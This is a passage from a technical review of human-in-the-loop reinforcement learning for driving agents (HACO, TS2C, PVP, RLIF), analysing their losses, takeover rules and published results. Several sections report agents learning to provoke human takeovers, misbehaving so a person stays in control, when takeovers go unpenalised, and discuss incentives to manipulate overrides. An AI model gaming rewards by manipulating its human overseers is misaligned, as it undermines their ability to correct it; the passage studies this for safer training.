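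With $\gamma=0.99$, an action that leads to a takeover with a cost of 1.6 two seconds later has a takeover value of about 1.3 if no other takeovers follow. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the approach to a dangerous spot as well as the final mistake.

### One pass through the algorithm

The actor combines the estimates of both critics and looks for a policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a_n\sim\pi_n}\big[\,Q(s,a_n)-\alpha\log\pi_n(a_n|s)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a_n)\,\big]$$

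Suppose driving straight on has a proxy value of 5.5 and a takeover value of 1.3, while moving left early has a proxy value of 5.0 and a takeover value of 0.3. Subtracting the takeover value from the proxy value, and ignoring the bonus for randomness, gives 4.2 for driving straight on and 4.7 for moving left, so moving left scores higher.

At each step of training, HACO does the following:

1. The agent observes the state and draws an action $a_n$ from its policy.
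2. The human looks at the situation and decides whether to take control, keep it or leave it to the agent.
3. The car executes the human's action $a_h$ if the human is in control, and $a_n$ if not.
4. The program calculates the cosine cost if a takeover has just begun, and otherwise sets the cost to zero.
5. The replay buffer stores the state, the agent's action and whether the human was in control, along with the human's action if there was one.
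6. Random batches of 1,024 steps from the buffer update the proxy critic, the takeover critic and the policy.

In HACO, learning begins after 100 steps, or about ten seconds of driving. In EGPO, it began after 10,000 steps, which would take up a third of a 50-minute session with a human. After training, the researchers discard both critics and the policy drives alone.

### Changing or removing the takeover cost

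Li and colleagues tested the takeover cost by training one agent with a constant cost of 1 and another with no cost at all.

| Takeover cost | Test return | Test safety cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (HACO) | 349 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Constant 1 | 23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| None | 85 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

Each of these ablations was run only once because human time was scarce, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs or supervisors. A drop from 0.83 to zero is unlikely to be chance, but the reasons for it are less certain.

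Without a takeover cost, the HACO agent drives straight towards the edge of the road, as the EGPO agent did without a limit on takeovers. The EGPO agent gained the environment's reward while the expert drove, which encouraged it to cause takeovers. In HACO, the high proxy values of the human's actions have the same effect, so the failure does not require an environment reward. Peng and colleagues later saw a similar failure in a preliminary experiment where they gave the agent a reward of +1 for each step of human driving. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would always be in control.

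With a constant cost, the agent never leaves its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to late reactions. If a correct action can incur the same penalty as the mistake before it, driving better does little to reduce the cost. Driving less does reduce it, provided that the supervisor puts up with a parked car. (The test return of 23 is a bit puzzling here, since the reward is mostly for distance. The car presumably crept forward in some episodes.)

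The experiment does not rule out another possible explanation. The cosine cost is probably well below 1 in many takeovers, so replacing it with a constant 1 also made the total penalty larger. The agent may have stood still because this larger penalty outweighed anything it could gain by driving. A run with a constant cost of, say, 0.2 would help separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

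EGPO suggests that a constant takeover penalty need not keep an agent from acting. It counted every takeover step as 1, and its agents still learned to drive, even in the small trial with a human supervisor. The reward for distance probably kept those cars moving. HACO's agent has no such reward, so HACO is more sensitive to how it penalizes takeovers.

### Later versions of the same losses

Two later methods reuse most of HACO's components. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the proxy loss and the cosine cost, and still applies that cost only at the first step of a takeover. It adds a fourth aim, to avoid disturbing the traffic behind. When the agent's acceleration rises above a threshold, a simple traffic model predicts how the following cars' speed will change over a short time, and the predicted change determines an extra cost. A separate critic adds up these costs over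 time, as the takeover critic does for takeover costs.

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) keeps HACO's three aims but replaces the human action with a hybrid one, which combines human input with a physics-based driving model. The aim is to keep the car safe even if the quality of the supervision deteriorates over time. Its policy objective also puts adjustable weights on the proxy value and the takeover value:

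$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\psi\,Q(s,a_n)-\alpha\log\pi_n(a_n|s)-\beta\,Q^{\text{int}}(s,a_n)\,\big]$$

Setting $\psi=\beta=1$ gives HACO's objective. The weights control how much proxy value the agent should give up to avoid a takeover, which nothing in the original objective does. But choosing them brings back a little of the tuning that dropping the reward was supposed to avoid. Huang and colleagues use similar weights.

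(Both papers give the TD loss as $(y-\tfrac12 Q)^2$. Taken literally, this would make $Q$ settle at twice its target, and the values would nearly double with every step back along the road. The ½ most likely belongs in front of the bracket.)

Huang and colleagues also repeated HACO's ablations, again with a single run each. With a constant cost, their agent stayed at its starting point, and without a takeover cost it drove towards the boundary. Both agents had a success rate of 0.02. The repetition is weak as independent confirmation because the figures are very close to those in the HACO paper, and single runs with different supervisors would normally differ more. The test returns are 25 and 82, compared with 23 and 85 for Li and colleagues, and a third ablation, with less frequent takeovers, has a success rate of 0.397 in both papers. It is also hard to see how a car that, according to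 Huang and colleagues, never moved in testing could reach its destination in 2% of episodes.

### Slow and cautious driving

Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their agents drive more conservatively than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A person rescuing a car usually slows it down first. The agent learns from these rescues to assign a high value to slowing down, so it tends to drive slowly and yield frequently at intersections.

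The cosine cost may add to this tendency. If the agent is accelerating and the human brakes, the cost is close to its maximum of 2. But if the agent is driving too slowly on a straight road, and the human takes over to raise the throttle from 0.1 to 0.9, the cost is zero. Li and colleagues do not discuss this asymmetry, and no experiment has tested how much it matters.

Li and colleagues do not report speeds, and the published scores do not show how slow the agents are. The test return does not show this either, even though the standard MetaDrive reward includes a term for speed. That term adds a small amount at every step in proportion to the current speed, so its total over a drive is proportional to the distance travelled. A car on a 300-metre route earns about 13.5 points from it at any speed, as long as it finishes before time runs out.

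Huang and colleagues plotted a HACO agent's position, speed and acceleration during one test drive, along with those of the cars behind it. The HACO agent came to a complete stop three times, while an agent using their own method stopped once, to yield at a roundabout. The HACO agent also braked more sharply, which forced the cars behind it to slow abruptly. Huang and colleagues chose this episode to show their method's advantages, so it cannot establish how often HACO agents drive like this, but it fits Li and colleagues' description of their own agents. Huang and colleagues' summary figures are harder to use because they are inconsistent. The main table lists disturbance rates in testing of 0.038 for HACO and 0.0023 for their method, but the ablation table gives 0.023 for the same method, ten times as high.

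Some of the hesitation may instead come from how HACO samples its training data. It stores the human's driving and the agent's in a single buffer and samples from it uniformly, so brief demonstrations rarely appear in a training batch. Peng and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to learn to accelerate at the start of an episode, even after the human had shown them several times. Each of these demonstrations lasts only a moment, and thousands of steps of ordinary driving soon outnumber them in the buffer.

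## 2023: guarding with an imperfect teacher (TS2C)

EGPO and HACO both assume a supervisor who drives well. Peng and colleagues had already tested EGPO with weaker ones. They replaced the main expert, which had a success rate of 86%, with two versions saved earlier in its training, which had success rates of 60% and 30%. The weaker experts led to more safety violations during training, and the resulting agents earned lower returns. They published these results as learning curves without final figures, so it is hard to say how large either effect was.

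They guess that an immature expert makes the switch trigger takeovers chaotically, which disrupts the agent's exploration. Xue and colleagues offer another explanation, that the supervising program limits what the agent can learn. They call this program the teacher and the agent the student.

In the paper's example, the car is stuck behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but the cautious teacher's policy is to stay behind. Under EGPO's switch, the teacher steers back into the lane each time the student pulls out, because overtaking is unlikely under the teacher's own policy. The student receives the environment's reward, but it cannot learn that overtaking earns more, because the replay buffer never contains a completed overtake.

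Other parts of EGPO also favor the teacher's actions. The CQL term raises the value of the teacher's action whether or not it was better than the student's, and the limit on takeovers penalizes disagreement with the teacher even if the student is right.

### Judging an action by its expected return

Teacher-student shared control (TS2C), the method Xue and colleagues propose, lets the student differ from the teacher as long as the difference is not expected to cost much. With $\pi_t$ for the teacher's policy and $\pi_n$ for the student's, the teacher takes over in state $s$ if

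$$V^{\pi_t}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_n(\cdot|s)}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon$$

Here $V^{\pi_t}(s)$ is the expected discounted return if the teacher drives from $s$ onward. $Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return if the car carries out the student's action $a$ for one step and the teacher drives from then on. The difference $V^{\pi_t}(s) - Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)$ is the expected loss in return from letting the student act once, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss the rule allows.

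Suppose the slow vehicle travels at 18 km/h, the reward is one point per metre, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A car following it covers half a metre per step, so following is worth about 50. If the student edges left, the teacher would have to steer back, which might reduce the value to 49.7. That drop is within a margin of 1.2, so the student keeps control. If the student accelerates towards the vehicle and the value drops to 40, the teacher takes over.

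Xue and colleagues explain that the student may overtake because overtaking has a high return. However, $Q^{\pi_t}$ assumes that the teacher is back in control after one step, so it does not measure the return of a whole overtake. The switch allows the first move to the left because it is within the margin. Once the car is in the free lane, even a cautious teacher might drive at 29 km/h, which is worth about 80, and from there continuing has the higher value. The switch could still block a manoeuvre whose value under the teacher stays low until it is complete.

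The rule also averages over everything the student might do. If the student has a 5% chance of swerving in a way that would lose 20 points, the average loss is 1 point and the student keeps control. EGPO's switch, which checks each proposed action, would be more likely to catch the swerve.

### The algorithm

TS2C has to learn the teacher's values because they are not available at the start. It trains ten networks with different starting weights on the same data, since a single network can be badly wrong in states missing from its training data. The teacher takes over if the networks' average estimate of the value lost by letting the student act exceeds $\varepsilon_1=1.2$. It also takes over if the variance of their estimates for the student's action exceeds $\varepsilon_2=2.5$, which suggests that the car is in an unfamiliar state. Xue and colleagues chose these thresholds to keep the average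 takeover rate below 5%.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. For 50,000 steps the teacher drives alone, with random noise added to its actions so that the car reaches a wider range of states. The ten networks learn to predict its return from the environment's rewards.
2. The student then begins to drive. At every step both policies propose an action, and the switch decides which one the car executes.
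3. The replay buffer stores the state, the executed action, the reward, the next state and whether the teacher takes over there.
4. The student's critic learns from these steps by TD learning, and its actor moves towards actions with a high estimated value, as in SAC.

The target for the critic is

$$y=r-\lambda\,\mathcal{T}(s')+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_{\text{mix}}(a'|s'),\qquad a'\sim\pi_{\text{mix}}$$

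where $\mathcal{T}(s')$ is 1 if the teacher takes over in the next state, and $\lambda$ is 1. The next action comes from the mixed policy, so provoking takeovers could pay off, as it did in EGPO without a limit. The penalty $\lambda$ counters this, and Xue and colleagues found that performance suffered without it.

TS2C makes much less use of each takeover than EGPO or HACO do. The buffer does not keep the overridden action, and no term in the loss compares that action with the teacher's. The student learns that the teacher took over and what reward followed, but it isn't trained to treat the teacher's action as better, which makes sense if the teacher is often wrong.

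### How much return the mixed policy can lose

Xue and colleagues prove that the mixed policy cannot do much worse than the teacher alone. If $J$ is the expected discounted return over a drive, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}})\ \ge\ J(\pi_t)-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\beta$ is the takeover rate, weighted towards states in which the two policies differ most. The proof adds up the cost of each step compared with letting the teacher drive. A step under the teacher's control costs nothing on average. A step under the student's control costs at most $\varepsilon$, since the teacher would otherwise have taken over. The discount factors add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the bound.

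With the settings from the experiments, $\varepsilon=1.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and a takeover rate of 5%, the possible loss is 0.95 × 1.2 / 0.01 = 114. (The appendix restates the bound without the factor $1-\beta$, which gives 120. That version is safer, because a weighted takeover rate is not the same as the share of steps the teacher drives.)

A loss of 114 is larger than any return the teacher could earn in the example above. At 29 km/h the teacher's discounted return is about 80, so the bound only guarantees that the mixed policy earns at least −34, which a parked car would satisfy. Guaranteeing 90% of the teacher's return would require a margin of about 0.08, or eight centimetres of progress, and the teacher would presumably take over far more often. The theorem explains why the rule is sensible, but at these settings it guarantees little about how the car will drive. It also assumes exact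 values, while TS2C has only the networks' estimates.

For comparison, Xue and colleagues analyze a rule based on actions. The teacher takes over if the average log-probability of its own actions under the student's policy falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$. This swaps the two policies' roles in EGPO's test, but both rules punish disagreement. The return of the mixed policy then satisfies

$$\big|J(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J(\pi_t)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H-\varepsilon}$$

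where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step and $H$ is the average randomness (entropy) of the teacher's policy. The gap grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the value-based rule. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first factor by 100 and the second by 10.

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the value-based rule, because $\varepsilon$ means different things in the two bounds. In the value-based rule, $\varepsilon$ is an amount of return, and returns grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\varepsilon$ is a fixed share of the largest possible return, the value-based bound also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The value-based rule's real advantage is that it limits the loss of return directly, whereas policies with only slightly different actions can have very different returns.

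Xue and colleagues also interpret the action-based bound as a ceiling on how far the mixed policy's return can rise above the teacher's. But with $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.05$ and $H-\varepsilon=0.01$, that ceiling is 1,343 points above the teacher's return, even though no policy can earn more than 100. Support for a ceiling therefore has to come from the slow-car example and the experiments.

A further result concerns the difference between training and driving alone. If $d$ stands for how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, then

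$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}}-d_n\rVert_1\ \le\ \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi_t(\cdot|s)-\pi_n(\cdot|s)\rVert_1$$

For behavior cloning, where the teacher does all the driving, the same bound holds with $\beta=1$. If the policies differ by 0.2 on average, the bound is 19.8 for cloning and 0.99 for TS2C with a takeover rate of 5%. The distance being bounded can never exceed 2, so only the TS2C bound is informative. Rare takeovers keep the training data close to the states the student will meet on its own.

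### The training-cost corollary

As in EGPO, the reward contains no penalty for a crash. To cover safety, Xue and colleagues define a combined reward $r-\eta c$, where $c$ is the safety cost of a step and $\eta$ is its weight, and use it to compute the values in the takeover rule. The bound on return then applies to the combined reward. Rearranging it gives a limit on the expected discounted cost $C$ during training:

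$$C(\pi_{\text{mix}})\ \le\ C(\pi_t)+\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)}+\frac{1}{\eta}\big[J(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J(\pi_t)\big]$$

The mixed policy's cost can exceed the teacher's by at most an amount that depends on the margin, plus an amount that depends on any extra return the mixed policy earns. With the settings above and $\eta=10$, a mixed policy that earns 20 points more than the teacher could have up to 11.4 + 2 = 13.4 more discounted crash events. The limit is loosest when the student outperforms the teacher, which is the aim of TS2C. A larger $\eta$ tightens the limit by making crashes count for more in the values.

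The published settings include no $\eta$, and the practical takeover rule appears to use the plain reward. If so, the corollary does not apply to the training runs that Xue and colleagues report.

### Do the students beat their teachers?

The main experiments use MetaDrive, with as many training and test scenes as EGPO's. Xue and colleagues saved a PPO agent at three stages of training to get teachers of high, medium and low skill. They compared TS2C with EGPO and Importance Advising, an older method in which the teacher takes over when the choice of action matters a lot. In their version of Importance Advising, ten actions are sampled from the teacher's policy, and the teacher takes over if the best and worst differ in value by more than 2.8, regardless of what the student proposes. They ran every method with four random seeds.

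They present the returns and training costs only as curves, so the comparison is one of rank rather than size:

| Teacher or baseline | Test return | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| High, medium and low PPO teachers | TS2C converges within 200,000 steps at every level; EGPO and Importance Advising stay near the medium and low teachers | Lower for TS2C than for both |
| SAC and PPO without a teacher | TS2C with the medium teacher is higher | Lower for TS2C |
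| Behavior cloning | TS2C with the medium teacher is higher | Zero for cloning, which does not drive during training |

TS2C's students surpassed their imperfect teachers on the test roads. They had access to the environment's reward, which would let a learner overtake a weak teacher even without help. But SAC, which had the same reward and no teacher, did worse in the same number of steps (again excluding those spent training the teacher). EGPO also had the reward, yet its students still performed close to its weaker teachers, which fits the idea of a ceiling better than the idea of chaotic takeovers.

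EGPO differs from TS2C in more than its switch, so comparing the two methods is not enough to show what limits EGPO's students. Xue and colleagues also ran TS2C with the action-based rule and everything else unchanged, and it performed poorly, which suggests that the switch is the cause. Using one value network instead of ten also hurt performance, while changing the variance threshold made little difference.

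TS2C had fewer safety violations during training even though its teacher took over less. This could be partly because a weak teacher causes crashes of its own, so giving it control more often is not necessarily safer.

Xue and colleagues then tested teachers trained with PPO, SAC and behavior cloning. With TS2C, the students again beat their teachers. EGPO did very badly with the SAC teacher, whose narrower range of actions led to frequent takeovers. TS2C needs only the teacher's value estimates, so the narrower range affects it much less.

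Outside driving, Xue and colleagues tested TS2C on three tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, training for 20,000 steps on Pendulum, 500,000 on Hopper and a million on Walker2d. TS2C outperformed SAC on all three. EGPO was best on Pendulum but did poorly on the other two, where a robot has to hop or walk. Pendulum has a single control, and they suggest that the best action there is never far from the teacher's, so forcing the student to stay close does little harm.

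### Other ways to limit a teacher's influence

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) based takeovers on estimated consequences before TS2C did. It uses a similar comparison to keep training safe, and also proves guarantees for the trained agent if the takeover rule meets certain conditions and the learner finds a nearly optimal policy. TS2C adds a lower bound on the return during training.

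Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) let the margin grow over time in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*. They train a teacher in a simple highway simulator and use it to guide a student in CARLA. Under their formula, the margin is almost zero in the first episode, 0.25 after 30 episodes and nearly 0.5 after 60. The teacher corrects nearly every inferior action at first, but later only those that are much worse than its own. Zhou and colleagues gradually reduce the interventions because relying on the teacher for too long would limit the student's final performance.

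*TGRL* (2023) addresses when to learn from a teacher rather than when to hand it control. The student uses the teacher's supervision only where that improves on learning from reward alone. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) triggers takeovers based on the current safety cost, with a threshold that adapts to the student's recent record. Its lane-changing agent had a 75% lower crash ratio than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and drove 6.9% faster. The teacher learned only from a reward for movement, but the student still needs a task reward and a safety cost.

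*UOPD* (2026) applies selective takeovers to agents that work through a task in several turns, with the teacher stepping in when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. A theorem in the paper expresses the gain in return in terms of how much more valuable each correction is than the action it replaced, so a takeover helps only as much as the teacher's action improves on the student's.

### Why the rule does not suit a human supervisor

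TS2C's switch relies on an estimate of the return the teacher would earn from any state, which is learned from the environment's reward. Xue and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation. A human supervisor provides actions and decides when to take over, but does not assign a value to each state. Learning those values from a person's driving would take 50,000 warm-up steps, or about 83 minutes at ten steps per second, which is longer than a whole HACO session. The person would also have to drive with random noise added to the controls, and the simulator would still have to supply a reward.

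Xue and colleagues suggest that unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent makes up its own goals, could provide a substitute reward. HACO's proxy values would be a poor substitute because HACO computes them by assuming that the human's action is better than the one it overrode, and a switch for imperfect teachers must allow for that assumption being wrong. TS2C therefore solves the problem of imperfect teachers only when a reward is available, and the problem remains open for reward-free learning from people.

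## 2023: fixed values for human and overridden actions (proxy value propagation)

Proxy value propagation (PVP) returns to HACO's setting, in which a person supervises and the learner receives no reward. Peng and colleagues designed it to fix three faults they had seen in HACO's agents, which drove jerkily, forgot what people had shown them, and struggled to learn rare but essential actions.

PVP is also simpler than HACO. It assigns fixed target values to the human action and the overridden action, and it omits HACO's separate takeover cost.

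### The loss

On every takeover step, PVP fits the critic to a value of +1 for the human action and −1 for the overridden action:

$$J^{\text{PV}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n,a_h)\sim\mathcal{B}_h}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big]$$

The buffer $\mathcal{B}_h$ holds only takeover steps. If the critic assigns 0.4 to the human's steering and 0.1 to the agent's, the loss is 0.36 + 1.21 = 1.57. Training raises the first value towards 1 and lowers the second towards −1.

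A second loss spreads these values to other states. It is the usual TD loss with the reward deleted:

$$J^{\text{TD}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,\hat a,s')\sim\mathcal{B}_h\cup\mathcal{B}_n}\Big[\big(Q(s,\hat a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

As before, $\hat a$ is the executed action and $Q'$ is the target network. The buffer $\mathcal{B}_n$ holds the steps on which the agent drove freely, so this loss covers everything the car did. The critic minimizes the sum of the two losses.

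The overridden action appears only in the first loss, because the car never executed it, and the agent's free actions appear only in the second loss. Peng and colleagues take the absence of a takeover as a sign that the human approves, but they don't give the critic a label for that approval.

Human actions appear in both losses, so they usually settle a little below 1. Suppose the critic could set each value independently and the two losses had equal weight. Minimizing $(Q-1)^2+(Q-y)^2$, where $y$ is the TD target, then gives

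$$Q(s,a_h)=\frac{1+y}{2}$$

A human action with a TD target of 0.9 would settle at 0.95. (This result, like the other calculations below of where values settle, follows from the loss but does not appear in the paper.)

The policy has only one aim, which is to choose actions with a high proxy value:

$$\max_{\mu_n}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s,\mu_n(s))\big]$$

The agent's policy is written $\mu_n(s)$ here because it always gives the same action in the same state.

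### Two buffers and a policy without noise

In HACO's single buffer, data from ordinary driving outnumbers data from brief demonstrations. The imbalance grows as the agent improves, because takeovers become rarer while free driving accumulates. PVP draws half of each training batch from the human buffer and half from the agent's.

Suppose the human has driven 1,000 of the 20,000 steps, and 30 of those show the car accelerating from a standstill. With uniform sampling, a batch of 100 steps contains five human steps, and only about one batch in seven includes any of the acceleration. With equal sampling, the batch contains 50 human steps, one or two of which show the acceleration.

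Peng and colleagues build PVP on two existing algorithms, TD3 for the driving agents and a deep Q-network (DQN) for MiniGrid, a game in which the agent walks through small rooms and opens doors. DQN has no actor. It computes a value for each action in a short list and picks the action with the highest value. Normally it also takes occasional random actions to explore, but Peng and colleagues remove these because supervisors had found noisy agents tiring. The agent therefore tries something new only when training changes its policy, and the human's actions have to provide much of the variety.

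One step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The human decides whether to take control by pressing a button, and keeps control for as long as they hold it.
3. The car executes the human's action if the button is down, and the agent's if not.
4. The program stores a takeover step in the human buffer, with both actions and the next state. It stores a free step in the agent's buffer, with the agent's action and the next state.
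5. The program draws equal batches from the two buffers. It computes the label loss on the human batch and the TD loss on both, and updates the critic.
6. In the TD3 version, the actor moves towards actions with a higher proxy value.

In MetaDrive, learning starts after 100 steps, with one update on a batch of 100 for each driving step after that. The main experiment's 40,000 steps take about an hour.

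Peng and colleagues advised the human supervisors to keep full control for the first one or two episodes of a session. The human buffer therefore begins with complete drives, in which every human action is labeled +1 and every action the untrained agent proposed is labeled −1.

### How the values spread

Without a reward, TD learning cannot create any values, since a $Q$ of zero everywhere already makes the TD loss zero. Other starting values shrink toward zero, because each full round of updates multiplies the largest of them by at most 0.99. A value of 0.5 from the network's random initial weights would fall to about 0.18 or less after 100 rounds. Everything the critic learns about driving therefore has to come from the labels.

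Suppose the car is heading for a cone and the human takes over and steers left, while the agent wanted to drive straight on. For simplicity, let the human's action have a value of exactly 1. The agent's action on the step before the takeover led to this state, so its TD target is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The step before that gets 0.99 × 0.99, and so on back along the road:

| Steps before the takeover | Time before the takeover | Target uses the best next action | Target uses the agent's next action, before it has learned to steer left |
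|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| 50 | 5 s | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| 100 | 10 s | 0.37 | −0.37 |

A single takeover can thus affect the value assigned to driving ten seconds before it, although propagating the value that far takes many updates. The table assumes that no other takeover occurs in between and that the agent would repeat the same approach.

The assumption that the human's action has a value of 1 is roughly right for takeovers of a second or more. If the driving after a takeover has a value of zero, the value of the last human action settles at 0.5, the one before at 0.75 and the one before that at 0.87. The value ten steps back is 0.99.

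### Who gets the blame for the cone?

The two right-hand columns of the table have opposite signs. The agent made its mistake before the takeover, when it failed to move over in time, but the −1 label applies to the action it proposed after the human had stepped in.

In the DQN version, the overridden action's value of −1 does not propagate to earlier steps, because the TD target uses only the best next action. At the cone, that is the human's action, which has a value of 1. The step that brought the car to the cone therefore gets a value of 0.99, almost as high as the human's action. This makes some sense, since arriving at the cone is not a disaster if the agent has learned to steer around it, but the agent gets no incentive to stay away from the cone in the first place.

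Peng and colleagues write the TD loss with a maximum for both versions, but TD3's target instead uses the action that a slowly updated copy of the actor would choose in the next state (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018, *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*). Before the agent has learned from the takeover, this copy would drive straight at the cone. That action has a value of −1, so the previous step gets −0.99, and the earlier steps toward the cone also get negative values. Once the agent has learned to steer left at the cone, the same calculation gives the previous step +0.99.

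The blame is therefore temporary in TD3, though two features of the algorithm prolong it. The copied actor moves half a percent of the way towards the current one at each update, so it needs about 140 updates, or 14 seconds of driving, to cover half the distance. TD3 also uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, so if these are 0.6 and −0.2 for the agent's new action, the target uses −0.2.

TD3 also lowers the values of the human's actions. In the middle of a takeover, the agent's choice in the next state is often another overridden action, with a value of −1. The label pulls the value of the human's action towards 1 while the TD target pulls it towards −0.99, so it settles near 0. This is still higher than the overridden action's value, and it rises as the agent improves, but early in training the gap between the two values is about half the gap between their labels.

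In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) directly penalize the step just before a takeover. They give that step a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then train the learner on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying that driver would teach the car to brake hard, when it would be much better to avoid the situation. PVP would give the driver's braking a value of +1.

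PVP and RLIF can lead the agent to choose different routes. Suppose the car can stay in its lane and reach the cone in ten steps, or change lanes now and take 60 steps to reach the next place where the human has driven. If the agent has learned the human's actions in both places, PVP gives the first route a value of 0.90 and the second 0.55, so the agent prefers to head for the cone and swerve. In RLIF, if the human would take over in both places, the first route has a value of −0.91 and the second −0.55, so the agent changes lanes early.

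RLIF doesn't need the human's corrections to be good, as long as the human tends to step in when the agent is doing badly. But its reward doesn't show what the agent should have done instead, so the agent has to learn that from the recorded driving or by trial and error, whereas PVP labels a good action at every step of a takeover.

### A CQL term with a limit

Multiplying out the squares in PVP's label loss reveals its connection to HACO. Writing $Q_h$ for the value of the human action and $Q_n$ for that of the overridden action,

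$$(Q_h-1)^2+(Q_n+1)^2=2\,(Q_n-Q_h)+Q_h^2+Q_n^2+2$$

The first term on the right is twice the comparison from CQL, which HACO also uses as its proxy loss. The two squared terms penalize large values, and the constant doesn't affect training. Peng and colleagues also describe PVP as CQL with added regularization.

The squared terms keep the values from growing without bound. In the earlier HACO example, the human's action had a value of 3 and the agent's had a value of 0. PVP's label loss for these values is (3 − 1)² + (0 + 1)² = 5, and training lowers the human's value towards 1.

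How far can HACO's values rise? In HACO, a human action settles at $y+w/2$, where $w$ is the weight of the comparison. Suppose people have taken over repeatedly along the same stretch of road and the agent has learned to choose their actions there. The next state is then worth as much as the current one, so $y=\gamma Q$. Leaving out the bonus for randomness,

$$Q=\gamma Q+\frac{w}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=\frac{w}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

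With $w=1$, which Peng and colleagues list for their own HACO runs, and $\gamma=0.99$, the values climb towards 50. With the original HACO weight of 10, they would climb towards 500. The same calculation for PVP is $Q=(1+0.99\,Q)/2$, which gives 0.99.

Values do seem to grow like this in practice. When Peng and colleagues trained an agent with the plain CQL term, its proxy values became much larger than PVP's, and the values of the executed actions were hard to tell apart from those of the agent's own actions. PVP's values stayed small, with a clear gap between the two kinds of action.

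The PVP paper argues that an unbounded loss keeps reinforcing extreme human actions, such as full steering, until the agent copies them. It also tests HACO agents saved during training on a straight road in CARLA, where steering should stay near zero. Their steering became less stable as training went on, while PVP's agents learned to keep to the lane. This was one toy test with one run of each method, but it fits the complaint about jerky driving.

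### Why the labels cannot be rewards

Rewarding the agent with +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones would not be enough for an unchanged TD update, which also requires the state that follows each action. At the cone, the recorded next state is the one the human's steering led to. Nobody knows where the car would have been if it had driven straight on, so there is no target for the overridden action. Executing that action to find out would mean hitting the cone. A simulator could save the scene and try both actions, but Peng and colleagues rule this out because a real car cannot do the same.

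A label avoids the problem by setting the value of the overridden action directly, without needing a next state.

The +1 for human actions could still be used as a reward, since the car executed those actions. But in the preliminary experiment that used this reward, the agent learned to misbehave so that the human stayed in control, and it learned nothing useful however much the human helped.

With $\gamma=0.99$, this incentive is a value of about 26 for a three-second takeover and 100 for endless human driving, compared with 0 for driving well alone. Under PVP, the value of a human action cannot exceed 1 however long the takeover lasts, provided the next state's value also stays at or below 1.

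### Does PVP reward provoked takeovers?

Both the EGPO and HACO agents drove towards the edge of the road when researchers removed the penalty for takeovers. Peng and colleagues want an agent that needs few takeovers, but PVP has no such penalty and its loss doesn't count takeovers in any other way. They explain why rewards led agents to provoke takeovers, but do not analyze whether PVP's fixed value labels could do so too.

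At the moment of a takeover, the agent gains nothing from having provoked it, because the action that made the human step in has a value of −1 and the action that would have satisfied the human has a value of +1. If the agent repeats the mistake, the buffer receives another −1 for it. This protection may not be enough by itself, because HACO's comparison also lowers the value of overridden actions, and its agent still failed without the takeover cost.

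The limit on PVP's values probably matters more. In HACO, each step of human driving has the same effect as a reward of $w/2$, so every extra second under human control adds to the total. The corresponding reward in PVP is the difference between the human action's value and its TD target:

$$\frac{1+y}{2}-y=\frac{1-y}{2}$$

This is 0.5 if the next state has a value of zero, but only about 0.01 once the values have reached their maximum, so the agent gains hardly anything by prolonging a takeover.

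Once the agent has learned the human's actions, it still has some reason to head for places where the human once took over. A state just before a place where the human has driven is worth up to 0.99, while a state from which the car never reaches such a place is worth close to 0. If the agent then does what the human did, no takeover is needed, and the only harm is that it swerves around the cone as late as the human had to. If it has not yet learned the human's action, TD3 gives the approach a negative value, so the agent has a reason to stay away. The DQN version lacks this safeguard.

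The complete drives at the start of training should also help, because they put +1 labels all along the route, so high values are not limited to places where something went wrong.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, offer some theoretical support. They study agents whose chosen action may be replaced before it is executed, and show that the solution depends on which next action the TD target uses. If the target uses the best next action, as in DQN, or the one the agent's own policy would choose, as in TD3, the solution is the policy that would be optimal without overrides, so the agent has no incentive to manipulate them. If the target instead uses the executed action, the values describe the mixture of the agent's policy and the overrides, and the agent may have an incentive to steer towards states where the overrides benefit it.

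PVP uses the two safe kinds of target, but Langlois and Everitt's result does not fully apply to it because they assume a fixed reward for every state and action. PVP has labels only where a human has taken over, so the agent's behavior affects which labels it gets.

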